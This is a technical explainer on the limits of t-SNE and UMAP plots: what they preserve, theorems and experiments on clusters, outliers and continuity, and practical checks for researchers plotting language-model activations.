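UMAP's local scale σᵢ corresponds to the Gaussian width in t-SNE. UMAP chooses σᵢ so that the weights of the k nearest neighbours sum to log₂ k. With k = 15, the sum is 3.91. The closest neighbour has a weight of 1, so the other 14 have an average weight of 0.21. All points outside the k nearest have a weight of zero.

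UMAP combines the weights from the two directions as w(i→j) + w(j→i) − w(i→j)w(j→i). If the two weights were the probabilities of independent events, this would be the probability that at least one occurs. Weights of 0.8 and 0.3 combine to 0.86, compared with an average of 0.55. If either weight is 1, the combined weight is 1, so a point stays fully connected to its closest neighbour even when the reverse weight is zero.

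Adding a constant to all the unsquared distances would leave UMAP's weights unchanged, since ρᵢ would rise by the same amount. Adding a constant to the squared distances changes the weights slightly. Suppose a point has k = 3 neighbours at squared distances 1, 3 and 5. Its unsquared distances exceed the closest neighbour's by 0, 0.73 and 1.24, and solving for σᵢ gives weights of 1, 0.385 and 0.200. Adding 100 to each squared distance changes the excesses to 0, 0.099 and 0.197, and the weights to 1, 0.413 and 0.172.

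The change stays small because √(s + c) is close to √c + s/(2√c) when c is large. The excess distances therefore become nearly proportional to the differences between the original squared distances, and σᵢ cancels the constant factor. This is consistent with an experiment in which Bergam and colleagues altered a dataset of single-cell measurements so that all its points were almost equidistant. UMAP drew much the same clusters as before but put them in different places.

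In the plane, UMAP measures the similarity of two points at distance d with the curve

ν(d) = 1 / (1 + a d²ᵇ).

UMAP chooses the constants a and b by fitting this curve to a simpler one, which equals 1 up to a distance called min_dist and then decays exponentially. When a = b = 1, the curve is the same as t-SNE's. According to the documentation of uwot, an R implementation of UMAP, these values correspond to a min_dist of about 0.23 and a slightly wider decay than usual. Unlike t-SNE, UMAP does not divide by a sum over all pairs.

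Writing wᵢⱼ for the combined weight and νᵢⱼ for the similarity in the plane, the part of the cost that depends on the layout is

−Σ [wᵢⱼ ln νᵢⱼ + (1 − wᵢⱼ) ln(1 − νᵢⱼ)].

Moving connected points together lowers the left-hand term, and moving unconnected points apart lowers the right-hand term. Differentiating ln ν gives a pull of strength 2ab d²ᵇ⁻¹ / (1 + a d²ᵇ) between two points, and differentiating ln(1 − ν) gives a push of strength 2b / (d(1 + a d²ᵇ)). With a = b = 1, the pull is d² times as strong as the push, so the two are equal at a distance of 1 and the pull is 100 times as strong at a distance of 10.

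Computing the push for every pair would take too long, so UMAP computes it for a random sample of pairs. It starts from a layout based on eigenvectors of the graph. In each pass, it visits each edge with a probability equal to the edge's weight and pulls the two ends together. It then picks a few points at random and pushes one end of the edge away from each of them, as if none were connected to it. The steps shrink to zero over the run. Because of the sampling, two runs with different random seeds give somewhat different plots.

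### Usual settings

The t-SNE defaults below follow *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (Yang, Chen and Corander, 2021), which used van der Maaten's software. For UMAP, the Python package's guide recommends 10 to 15 neighbours, and uwot's *umap* function uses 15.

| Setting | Usual value | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| t-SNE: perplexity | 30 (typical range 5–50) | Effective number of neighbours per point |
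| t-SNE: early exaggeration | factor of 12 for 250 steps | How tightly neighbours clump before the layout sets |
| t-SNE: number of steps | 1,000 | How close the layout gets to a resting point |
| UMAP: n_neighbors | 15 (typical range 5–50) | Number of neighbours in the graph; larger values favour broad structure over detail |
| UMAP: min_dist | 0.1 in Python, 0.01 in uwot | How closely points can pack together in the plot |
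| UMAP: negative_sample_rate | 5 | Random points to push away from for each pull |

McInnes and colleagues call UMAP's min_dist "an essentially aesthetic parameter", so clusters in a plot can look compact and well spaced partly because of a choice about appearance.

### What a linear map preserves

A linear plot such as PCA applies one formula to every point, f(x) = Ax + b, where A is a matrix with two rows. (Strictly, the offset b makes the map affine.) From this formula alone it follows that the plot preserves:

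- **Straight lines.** Points x + sv, for different numbers s, land at f(x) + sAv, which again lie on a straight line.
- **Parallels.** The shift from x to x + v is always Av in the plot, wherever x is.
- **Midpoints.** The point halfway between x and z lands halfway between f(x) and f(z).
- **Ratios along a line.** A point 30% of the way from x to z lands 30% of the way from f(x) to f(z).

A linear map can lose information, since differences along any direction v with Av = 0 disappear from the plot. It can also change angles and distances. But it preserves the properties that claims of linear structure rely on, which are parallel shifts for a shared concept direction, and straightness and relative spacing for a graded line. Separability carries over only from the plot to activation space. If the line u·f(x) + c = 0, where f(x) = Ax + b, separates two classes in the plot, then the hyperplane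 (Aᵀu)·x + u·b + c = 0 separates them in activation space.

Neither t-SNE nor UMAP enforces any of these properties. Both methods' cost functions depend on neighbour weights, which do not determine whether three points are in line. Suppose a dataset includes points at 0, 1 and 2 on a straight line, with squared distances of 1, 1 and 4. Adding 100 to every squared distance in the dataset turns these into 101, 101 and 104. The points now form a triangle, and the angle at the middle one falls from 180° to 61°. t-SNE's cost function is identical in the two cases, so no t-SNE plot can show whether the three points were in line or formed a triangle.

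t-SNE may not draw a straight line even when the data form one. Linderman and Steinerberger ran it with default settings on points along a line in three dimensions. The random start left pieces of the line interlocked after early exaggeration, and the later steps could not untangle them. A much stronger exaggeration with a smaller step size put the points back in order.

The plots also don't reliably show whether shifts are parallel or classes are linearly separable. In the earlier example, the four clusters sat at heights t and −t in a third coordinate. Raising t from 0 to 1 made the XOR of sentiment and tone linearly separable but turned the two sentiment shifts from parallel to perpendicular.

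Suppose each cluster contains 500 points with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the first two coordinates. All points in a cluster have the same third coordinate, so changing t doesn't affect distances within a cluster. With k = 15, UMAP's graph connects each point only to points in its own cluster, so the graph is identical at t = 0 and t = 1. With a perplexity of 30, t-SNE gives points in other clusters probabilities below a billionth in both cases. Here, neither method can show whether there is one shared direction or two perpendicular ones, or whether a concept is separable.

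The axes of these plots are arbitrary too. Both objective functions depend on the layout only through the distances between points, so rotating or reflecting a finished layout gives another that is equally good. McInnes and colleagues write that the dimensions of a UMAP plot have "no specific meaning", unlike those of PCA, and they recommend linear methods when interpreting the dimensions is critical.

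A straight line drawn between two clouds in a t-SNE plot separates only the plotted points and does not correspond to any hyperplane in activation space. Standard t-SNE gives positions only for the points it started with and has no rule for placing a new activation vector. UMAP software can place new points, but it uses their neighbours to do so, and a straight line in the plot can match a boundary of any shape in activation space.

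### Clusters that t-SNE provably shows

t-SNE is still a useful tool for finding clusters, and mathematicians have proved that it succeeds under certain conditions. Linderman and Steinerberger showed that early exaggeration shrinks each cluster in the plot exponentially fast to a small ball. Their main condition is that pᵢⱼ ≥ 1/(10nm) for any two points i and j in the same cluster, where m is the size of the cluster. The size of the ball depends on how much probability links its points to points in other clusters. The theorem allows two clusters to land on top of each other, but Linderman and Steinerberger argue that this is extremely unlikely from a random start.

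Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, closed this gap by tracking the centres of the clusters as well. They count a plot as a full visualisation if any two points in a cluster are at most half as far from each other as from any point outside it. Their theorem requires two things of the data, for some positive number γ:

- **Round clusters.** Each cluster has a number β such that all squared distances within it are at least β/(1 + γ), and every point has at least 51% of its cluster within squared distance β.
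- **Separation.** Squared distances between clusters are at least 1 + γ log n times the larger of the two β's.

If these conditions hold, there are not too many clusters and the settings are suitable, t-SNE produces a full visualisation with a probability of at least 99% over random starts. For Gaussian clusters in d dimensions, means about d^(1/4) apart are enough, up to logarithmic factors, whereas random linear projections need a gap of the order of √d. Arora and colleagues give an example with ten Gaussians whose centres are half a radius apart. t-SNE separates them, while PCA and a random projection merge them into one mass.

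However, the theorem is about very large n and d, and the logarithmic factors are not small at ordinary sizes. For 2,000 points in two Gaussian classes in 4,096 dimensions, the stated conditions require a gap of roughly calculated size over 100, although almost all of a point's neighbours already share its class at a gap of 16. The exaggeration factor must also be far above k²√n log n, where k is the number of clusters. That expression is about 1,360 here, and the default factor is 12. The proof explains why t-SNE finds clusters, but it can't be used to verify a particular plot of activations.

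Yang, Chen and Corander checked the conditions on real data. In a standard benchmark of object photographs, 23% of the pairs within clusters violated the condition of Linderman and Steinerberger, and in one of handwritten digits, 48% did. Every dataset they tested failed the separation condition of Arora and colleagues at every γ they tried. A plot can still be good when a condition fails, because the theorems give only sufficient conditions. But Yang and colleagues also found five datasets whose neighbour tables had clear clusters that t-SNE did not show. Verma noted in a lecture that no theoretical results existed for UMAP.

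Even where the guarantees hold, they concern clusters, not directions. If the four XOR clusters are round Gaussians in many dimensions and far enough apart, the theorem guarantees four visible groups even at t = 0, where the XOR is not linearly separable. Arora and colleagues also prove that if two high-dimensional Gaussians have the same centre and one is between 1.5 and 10 times as wide as the other, t-SNE shows all but a small fraction of the narrower one's points as a distinct cluster. The difference in means is zero, and with a ratio of 2, the best hyperplane classifies only 58% of the points correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

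## What cannot be read off the finished plot

If clusters in the data are tight and far enough apart, t-SNE is guaranteed to show them. But a reader has only the plot and has to reason back from it to the data. Readers commonly infer how strong, wide and far apart the clusters are, whether a stray point is an outlier, and whether a trend is continuous. Proofs rule out some of these inferences, and experiments on images, news articles and cells show how badly others can fail.

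### How strong the clusters are

Bergam and colleagues proved that a t-SNE plot with widely separated clusters can come from data that are hardly clustered at all. For any dataset, any division of it into clusters of at least two points, and any factor ε between 0 and 1, there is a second dataset whose silhouette score, a standard measure of cluster strength, is ε times that of the first. t-SNE's possible plots, which are all the layouts where the slope of the cost is zero and a run can settle, are exactly the same for both datasets at every perplexity. Bergam and colleagues proved similar results for two other standard measures of cluster strength.

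The proof uses t-SNE's invariance to adding a constant to every squared distance. Suppose half the points are at one spot and half are at another, a distance of 1 away. The silhouette score is 1, the highest possible. After adding 100 to each squared distance, points in the same cluster are 10 apart and points in different clusters are √101 ≈ 10.05 apart, so the score drops to about 0.005. t-SNE's cost function is the same for both datasets.

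Bergam and colleagues also built such an impostor from a real dataset of gene measurements for 2,638 cells in 50 dimensions. The impostor's clusters were far weaker, but its t-SNE plot was hard to tell from the original's. Ranking the distances between cells from smallest to largest gave the same order in both datasets, so every cell kept its nearest neighbours.

Nearly identical data can also give unrelated plots. For any two layouts that t-SNE can produce from n points, and any tolerance, there are two datasets that could have produced them and whose squared distances agree to within that tolerance. This is because adding a large constant to a dataset's squared distances and rescaling brings it close to a regular simplex, a set of points that are all equally far apart. When Bergam and colleagues perturbed a 200-point simplex in several ways, with squared distances agreeing to within 1%,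 t-SNE produced very different plots. UMAP was just as unstable on these datasets.

This matters more for activations the closer they are to equidistant. With independent noise in 4,096 dimensions, squared distances between points typically vary by only about 2% around their average. If the noise filled only 100 dimensions, they would vary by about 14%, and the plots should be more stable.

### What happens to a separating hyperplane

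Weak clusters do not imply a weak linear concept, as the impostor datasets illustrate. The construction described earlier adds c to every squared distance by giving each point its own extra coordinate, set to √(c/2). Any other way of adding c gives the same dataset up to a rotation, reflection or shift, because the distances determine the shape of a set of points.

Adding coordinates leaves the original ones unchanged. If w·x + b was positive for exactly the points with a concept, it still is, as long as w is zero on the new coordinates. The points also stay the same distance from the hyperplane. In the example with two spots, the silhouette score falls from 1 to 0.005, but the original coordinate is still 0 for one cluster and 1 for the other.

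A direction estimated from the impostor has the same held-out accuracy as one estimated from the original, however low the silhouette score. Suppose the direction is the difference in means between m examples of each class. The new coordinates add c/m to the squared length of this difference, but a fresh example has zeros in all the coordinates that belong to the training examples, so its dot product with the difference in means is the same as before. The midpoint between the classes doesn't move either, because the two classes' extra terms cancel.

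The theorem undermines claims about the strength of clusters, but it neither undermines nor supports claims of linear separability. Once every point has its own extra coordinate, some hyperplane separates the plotted points under any labelling, including random labels and the XOR labelling of four clusters in a plane. For the XOR labelling, a hyperplane's accuracy on fresh examples still can't exceed 75%. The t-SNE plot is the same with and without the extra coordinates, so it can't show whether any hyperplane fits the labels.

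Adding a constant to all squared distances can hide a shared direction in single pairs while preserving it in the average. Suppose the shift from a negative text to its positive counterpart is the same vector in every pair, with a squared length of 4. Adding 100 to all squared distances reduces the cosine between two pairs' shifts from 1 to 4/104 ≈ 0.04, but the average shift over 500 pairs still has a cosine of about 0.98 with the original direction.

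### How far apart and how wide the clusters are

Two neighbouring clusters are not necessarily more alike than two at opposite edges of the plot. When clusters have no near neighbours in common, the distance between them has almost no effect on t-SNE's cost function. Probabilities that were already close to zero stay close to zero even if one cluster is moved ten times farther away. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) cites earlier warnings that the relative positions and sizes of clusters in these plots may not reflect the original space.

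No method can avoid distorting some distances. Suppose that 10,000 activation vectors are all equally far apart. Let d be the smallest distance between two points in a plot of them, and D the largest. Discs of diameter d centered on the points do not overlap, and together they fit in a region of diameter D + d. A disc has the largest area of any region with a given diameter, so 10,000d² ≤ (D + d)², which gives D ≥ 99d. Any plot of these vectors therefore shows some of the equal distances as at least 99 times as long as others.

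Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, prove that whatever method is used to plot random points from a high-dimensional sphere, almost every point lands very close to some point that was far from it in the data. They also show that for exactly equidistant points, the layout with the lowest t-SNE loss puts all the points on a single spot. If the Gaussian around every point has the same fixed width, the lowest-loss layout for random points from the sphere puts nearly all of them in one tiny ball.

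These last results are about the best possible layout. In practice, t-SNE sets the widths from the perplexity and stops at whatever local minimum it reaches. In Li and Mossel's experiments, t-SNE mostly did separate two halves of a sphere with a gap between them, but it lost the structure within each half.

Cluster widths are no more reliable than distances. Suppose two clusters are far apart and have 500 points each and the same shape, but one is ten times as wide as the other. t-SNE's σ is ten times as large in the wide cluster, so the neighbour probabilities are the same in both. UMAP's local scale has the same effect. Neither cost function contains information about which cluster is wider, so a compact cluster of positive texts beside a loose one of negative texts is not evidence that the model's activations vary less for positive texts. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion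 in nonlinear data embeddings* lists missed differences in density and exaggerated differences between clusters among the known faults of both methods.

### Whether a point is an outlier

An activation vector that lies far from all the others may come from a mislabelled text, an unusual prompt or an error in the code, but a t-SNE plot may not show how isolated it is. Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE limits how far any point can stand apart in the plot. They measure this by α, the width of the widest flat strip that separates the point from all the others, divided by the largest distance between any two of those others (or by 1, if that distance is smaller than 1). In any layout where t-SNE can settle, α is at most 3.266 plus a term that vanishes as the number of points grows. This holds for any input, even one in which a point is a million times farther away than all the others.

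The limit comes from a mismatch between similarities in the data and in the plot. Each point's similarities in the data sum to at least 1/(2n), however isolated it is, but its similarities in the plot shrink towards zero as it moves away from the other points. If the rest of the plot is 10 units wide and an outlier is 100 units from its nearest neighbour, the outlier's similarities in the plot sum to at most about 1/(99n), roughly a fiftieth of the minimum in the data. Attraction therefore outweighs repulsion, and the outlier moves inwards.

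In practice, t-SNE suppresses outliers much more than the theorem requires. In experiments, it seldom showed an outlier with α above 0.2. One test used 5,050 credit-card transactions, 50 of them fraudulent. All 50 counted as outliers in the data, but t-SNE mixed them with the rest, while PCA kept most of them separate. UMAP also suppressed outliers and tended to place them deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE often left them at the edge.

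A t-SNE plot can also make the category of unfamiliar inputs look far more certain than it is. In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) recorded the internal features of an image classifier trained on ten categories of animals and vehicles. They used new images from those categories and photographs of textures, which belong to none of them. In the t-SNE plot, some textures landed inside compact clusters of deer, trucks or cars. In the full feature space, these texture images resembled both datasets.

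### Clusters that the plot hides

A single mixed cloud is weak evidence that the data have no clusters. Yang and colleagues found clusters that t-SNE did not show in five datasets, including 58,000 records from the space shuttle and 120,024 radar measurements of forests. They ran t-SNE for 10,000 steps, ten times the default. On the three smallest datasets, they also tried perplexities from 10 to 150 and two other ways of minimising t-SNE's objective. These often reached a lower value but still showed no major clusters. Another method, Stochastic Cluster Embedding, did show the clusters, even though its layouts scored higher on t-SNE's objective. The fault therefore lies in the objective itself, and a longer or better search will not correct it.

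One extra point can hide clusters in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussians in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clusters. When they added a single point at the mean of the dataset, the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while the PCA plot hardly changed. The same happened with 1,000 and 5,000 points.

This happens because of how distances work in high dimensions. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate, two points from the same Gaussian have a squared distance of about 4,000, because both points contribute noise. A point's squared distance to the mean of the dataset is only about 2,000, plus a quarter of the squared distance between the centres of the two Gaussians. Unless the centres are very far apart, the point added at the mean becomes the nearest neighbour of almost every other point.

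For example, suppose the two Gaussian clusters are 20 apart and the perplexity is 30. A typical point originally gives over 99% of its neighbour probability to its own cluster. After the addition, the new point would receive more than half of that probability. To keep the perplexity at 30, the search has to widen the typical point's Gaussian kernel until the rest is spread over hundreds of points. By a rough calculation, about 53% of the probability goes to the added point, 36% to the typical point's own cluster and 11% to the other cluster.

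At perplexity 1, the lowest possible value, t-SNE's cost function can be the same whether or not the data has clusters. Bergam and colleagues constructed one dataset of equidistant points (silhouette score 0) and another with two clusters (silhouette score 0.42). After they added one point at the centre of each, t-SNE could produce exactly the same set of plots from both.

They also tested 2,225 BBC News articles on five topics, representing each article as a vector of 1,024 numbers from RoBERTa, an older language model. They created new points by averaging ten random articles, then averaging the result with the centre of a large cluster. Adding 220 such points, about 10% of the dataset, roughly halved the articles' silhouette score in the t-SNE plot, using the topics as clusters. Adding 1,100 distant outliers, about 50% of the dataset, did not degrade the clusters.

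UMAP reacted less to a single added point, probably because it caps the weight of the closest neighbour at 1 out of a fixed total (3.91 for 15 neighbours). The other 14 neighbours still come from the point's own cluster and keep their share. Several added points could still change the shape of UMAP's clusters considerably. On the BBC articles, however, distant outliers damaged UMAP's clusters more than t-SNE's, because UMAP placed the outliers among the articles.

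The experiments by Bergam and colleagues show that a plot's appearance can depend on a small part of the dataset that has nothing to do with the concept. The researchers chose the positions of the added points to disrupt the plot, so the experiments don't show how often ordinary activations include such points.

### Whether a trend is continuous

A graded concept should give a continuous range of activations, with lukewarm praise somewhere between neutral and enthusiastic texts. A plot with two separate clusters and nothing between them does not rule this out, as Liu and colleagues show. They drew 500 points from two overlapping Gaussians in two dimensions, so the plot did not have to discard any dimensions. t-SNE still split the overlapping groups into two distinct clusters at a perplexity of 50, and into many small fragments at a perplexity of 5.

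To find out why, they held the finished plot fixed, added one new point to the data and calculated its best position in the plot. They then moved the new point in a straight line from the centre of one Gaussian to the centre of the other. Its position in the plot stayed on one side until the point was 47% of the way along, then jumped to the other cluster at 48%.

A theorem in the same paper explains the jump for two equal groups that are far apart in the plot. Near the midpoint between them, the forces pull a point onto the line between the clusters but push it away from the middle along that line, so a slight difference in similarity decides which side it moves to. A text of intermediate warmth would therefore end up in one cluster or the other, and the plot would look more categorical than the activations are.

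Liu and colleagues' method assumes that adding one point hardly moves the others. In tests on simulated data, image features and cell measurements, with 1,000 to 5,000 points, the positions changed by about 3–7% overall. But Liu and colleagues started each second run from the finished layout of the first, which favours small changes. The single point that destroyed two clusters was added in the worst possible place, to data whose points were almost equidistant. The assumption is reasonable for ordinary additions to ordinary data, but not in general.

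t-SNE and UMAP can split data that has no gaps or clusters into separate groups. A common test is the Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions. With 1,000 points and a perplexity of 150, t-SNE split the sheet into two pieces. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, ran the same kind of test with UMAP. UMAP never recovered the original sheet, and it produced distinct islands at some settings for the number of neighbours.

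t-SNE can tear a continuous sheet partly because its loss penalizes long tears only lightly. The attraction between two neighbours adds ln(1 + d²), weighted by their probability, to the loss, where d is their distance in the plot. Moving them from a distance of 1 to 100 raises the logarithm only from 0.69 to 9.2. A tear stretches only the pairs that lie across it, and the extra room lets all the other points spread out.

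*On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (Calder, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple setting in which the data and the plot are both one-dimensional and the number of points grows without limit. Exactly one smooth layout minimizes t-SNE's objective in this limit, but infinitely many layouts with breaks do equally well. When the data have more dimensions than the plot, as they do in practice, the paper shows that the limiting problem can lack a best layout. The positions of breaks in a t-SNE plot can therefore be arbitrary, and islands are not evidence against a graded concept.

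### Limits on any two-dimensional plot

A better algorithm could avoid some of these faults but not all of them. In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) ask how many dimensions any method needs to keep neighbours close and non-neighbours apart. They treat the data as a graph in which lines join neighbouring points. A layout preserves the graph at level α if, for some distance r, all neighbours are less than r apart and all non-neighbours are at least αr apart. (This α is unrelated to the one for outliers.) At α = 1, joining all points less than r apart recovers the graph. Smaller values allow some non-neighbours to be closer together than some neighbours.

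For almost all graphs on n points, the required number of dimensions grows at least in proportion to log n. This holds for all but the most extreme cluster structure. For sparse graphs, in which each point has the same small number of neighbours, the number grows only slightly more slowly. No method with a fixed number of dimensions can therefore continue to meet this requirement as datasets grow.

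At the usual size of a dataset, though, the proven bounds are weak. For 10,000 points with 16 neighbours each and α = 1, the formula for sparse graphs gives a lower bound of only about 1.6 dimensions, which the ordinary plane already exceeds because it counts as 3 on the paper's measure. The bound for layouts in ordinary Euclidean space at α = 1 is much stronger, and almost all graphs on 10,000 points need over 600 dimensions. But a typical graph in that theorem joins about half of all pairs, far more than a table of nearest neighbours does. The results explain why we should expect neighbourhood errors in large plots, but they don't show how many errors a particular plot of activations contains.

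Snoeck and colleagues point out that a plot can lose many individual neighbour relations and still show the correct groups. This is compatible with the proofs that t-SNE shows well-separated clusters.

### The dispute over single-cell plots

Biologists have argued about these plots for years and measured their errors in detail. In single-cell data, each point is a cell and each coordinate is a gene's activity. Chari and Pachter argue that t-SNE and UMAP plots distort such data so much that they are "counter-productive" even for exploration.

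They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the plot with its 30 nearest neighbours in the full gene space. The average mismatch was consistently above 0.7 on a scale where 1 means no overlap, which corresponds to fewer than 14 shared neighbours out of 30. They also ranked cell types by their distance from each other, and the rankings in the plots correlated with those in the gene space at 0.4 at most. In groups of equidistant cells and groups of near neighbours, the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest was 4 to 200 times as large in the plot as in the original data.

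Their results on mixing are the closest to how interpretability papers use these plots. They took cells from mouse embryos grown inside and outside the uterus and measured what share of each cell's neighbours came from the same condition. With one way of scaling the data, the plot made the difference between the conditions look larger, because they were well mixed in the gene space but less so in the plot. With another, it made the difference look smaller, because populations that were completely unmixed in the gene space appeared well mixed in the plot.

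In their best-known example, Chari and Pachter trained a neural network to arrange cells in the outline of an elephant while preserving the distances between cells as well as possible. They measured how well the elephant, t-SNE and UMAP plots preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type. The elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP overall, and better on the spread within types in every dataset.

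*The art of seeing the elephant in the room* (Lause, Berens and Kobak, 2024) reproduced these figures but rejected the conclusion. Both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP are not designed to preserve, and the elephant plot visibly mixes the cell types. The paper therefore compared the same plots on the same three datasets with additional measures of neighbourhoods and clusters, using the 10 nearest neighbours.

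| Measure | t-SNE and UMAP | Two-dimensional PCA and the elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Cell type predicted correctly from neighbours in the plot | over 90% | under 62% |
| True neighbours that are still neighbours in the plot | over 15%, but under 40% | under 5% |
| Silhouette score of the cell types in the plot | more than 0.3 higher | lower |

The table supports both sides. Most of a cell's neighbours in the plot are not its true neighbours, as Chari and Pachter found, but they are usually cells of the same type. Lause and colleagues agree that the plots distort distances and advise against using plotted positions for further calculations. They recommend using the plots to form hypotheses, which researchers should then check in the original data. The two groups still disagree about whether a plot with these errors helps or harms someone looking for ideas.

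One result in the reply also illustrates Bergam and colleagues' theorem. The cell types had much higher silhouette scores in the t-SNE and UMAP plots than in the gene space. Lause and colleagues see this as a reason not to preserve high-dimensional distances, because those distances hide groups that biologists care about. It also means that a separation score computed from plotted positions, as in some work on refusal in language models, can be far higher than the same score computed from the activations.

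The high accuracy for cell types may not carry over to concepts in language models. The original studies defined the cell types by clustering the cells, so cells of one type were already likely to be near neighbours. Lause and colleagues checked for this bias with simulated cells whose types they knew. t-SNE and UMAP again separated the types, but those types were also groups of similar cells. Labels such as "positive" and "negative" come from the meaning of a text, and texts with the same label need not be near neighbours, even when a hyperplane separates the two classes almost perfectly.

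## How to check a t-SNE or UMAP plot before relying on it

People who defend t-SNE and UMAP mostly defend them as tools for exploration. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), who include one of UMAP's inventors, make the fullest case for this use in their review, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*. They compare the plots to microscopes because the plots let researchers notice things they weren't looking for. In the team's own work, plots revealed clusters of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts and a common precursor of two cell types. Plots also help catch errors such as wrong labels and duplicated samples.

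In one example close to language-model research, they used a language model to turn each of 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia into a vector of 768 numbers, then plotted the vectors. t-SNE and UMAP showed clusters for topics such as video games and mathematics. The first two principal components explained less than 7% of the variance, and the PCA plot showed no distinct clusters. The nonlinear plots were clearly better for finding out what kinds of text a dataset contains. A similar plot of activations might show that many of the "negative" reviews are in Spanish, or that one prompt appears 200 times.

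De Bodt and colleagues write that a two-dimensional plot "should not be used to support definitive scientific statements about the data". They advise independently testing every hypothesis that comes from a plot.

### How researchers misuse the plots

*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 136 papers from data-visualisation journals and conferences. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them and UMAP in 31. The review rates both methods as suited to finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, though the rating for outliers conflicts with the theorem that t-SNE limits how far any point can stand apart. It rates them as unsuited to comparing distances between points, distances between clusters, the density of clusters, or the separability of labelled classes. Papers that offer a plot as evidence of a linear concept usually use it to judge class separability.

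Papers generally chose suitable methods for the first group of tasks but often not for the second. Around half the uses of PCA and of multidimensional scaling, which tries to preserve distances, were for unsuitable tasks. UMAP had the highest rate of misuse of the four main methods. Forty-four percent of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. Almost no papers reported their settings or random seeds, so the review could judge only whether the method suited the task.

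Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who use such plots. Eight had tuned the settings by hand to get an interpretable or attractive plot with well-separated groups, and four had done so without understanding what the settings did. Five said fellow researchers recommended t-SNE and UMAP, and two followed such advice from advisors or senior colleagues without reservation. Three used UMAP because they feared reviewers would criticise the alternatives. Five of eight experts interviewed separately blamed the polished t-SNE and UMAP software, which is easier to find and run than the alternatives.

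These samples are too small to give reliable rates, but the hand-tuning is worrying. If someone adjusts a plot until the classes separate, the separation is very weak evidence about the data. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) found similar problems in physics, chemistry, biology and business. Neither review looked specifically at interpretability research.

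Most of the safeguards are decisions to make before drawing the first plot.

### Choose the layer and token position

A 32-layer model produces 1,600 activation vectors for a 50-token text, one per token per layer. The claim should determine which of them to plot. For example, a claim about how the model summarises a review calls for a vector from a token near the end, after the model has read the review.

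Looking through every layer and showing only the best one is a form of tuning. If a plot without real structure had a 10% chance of looking separated, the best of 32 independent plots would look separated 97% of the time. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the true figure is lower, but the problem remains. Choosing the layer on separate data or showing the plots for all layers avoids it.

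It's also best to plot one vector per text. If you plot several, a point's nearest neighbours may be vectors for other tokens in the same text, which automatically have the same label.

### Look for very large coordinates

In many language models, a few tokens have enormous values, called massive activations, in a few coordinates. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces them through Llama and Qwen models. An early layer writes the extreme values, they persist through the middle of the network, and a late layer cancels them. In Llama 2 7B, they last from layer 2 to layer 31 of 32, so they are present in almost every layer that a researcher might plot.

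Tokens with massive activations are nearly always the first token or delimiters such as full stops and newlines. In each of seven models, over 98% of the vocabulary developed them when placed first. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations make the first token hundreds or thousands of times larger than other tokens. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single coordinate in the input to one part of the network controls whether a token develops them, and that this coordinate's position is fixed for each model.

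These tokens can distort a plot in at least two ways. If some texts end in a full stop and others don't, a plot of the last token may split on punctuation. Averaging over all the tokens of a text can be worse. Suppose the first token's vector is 1,000 times as long as an ordinary one and nearly the same in every text. It contributes 50 times the ordinary length to an average over 20 tokens, and 40 times to an average over 25. That difference of 10 comes from text length alone, and the ordinary tokens together contribute at most 1 to either average, so the plot would sort the texts by length. Leaving out the first token before averaging avoids this.

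Large coordinates can also affect ordinary tokens. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) studied four older models with 768 coordinates each, including GPT-2 and BERT. In the later layers, one to five "rogue dimensions" largely determined which tokens counted as similar. In layer 11 of BERT, cosine similarities computed with and without one coordinate shared only about 5% of their variance. In GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated similarity had little effect on the models' predictions, so a plot's appearance can depend mostly on coordinates the model hardly uses.

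A simple check is to compute the variance of each coordinate. A coordinate's share of the total variance is also its share of the average squared distance between two points, because that average is twice the sum of the variances. If a few coordinates account for a large share, the next step is to find each point's neighbours again without them and report how many neighbours change.

### Decide on centring, scaling and PCA

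Common ways of preparing activations can change which points are neighbours, often without changing whether a hyperplane separates the classes.

| Step | Neighbours by ordinary distance | Neighbours by cosine similarity | Linear separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean vector | Unchanged | Can change | Unchanged |
| Divide each coordinate by its standard deviation | Can change | Can change | Unchanged |
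| Scale every vector to length 1 | Can change | Unchanged | Can change |
| Keep only the top 50 principal components | Can change | Can change | Can be lost |

A single high-variance coordinate can greatly change which points are neighbours. In the earlier example of two classes in 4,096 dimensions with means 16 apart, 99% of a point's 30 nearest neighbours share its class. By a rough calculation, adding one coordinate that is unrelated to the concept and has a standard deviation of 1,000 lowers that share to about 55%, because the nearest neighbours are then mostly points with similar values in that coordinate.

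Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation brings the share of same-class neighbours back to about 99% if the difference between the classes is spread over many coordinates. But if the difference lies entirely in one coordinate, that coordinate's standard deviation is about 8, because it includes the gap between the classes. Dividing by it shrinks the gap from 16 to 2, and the share is then only about 52%. In all these cases, the best hyperplane still classifies more than 99.999% of points correctly.

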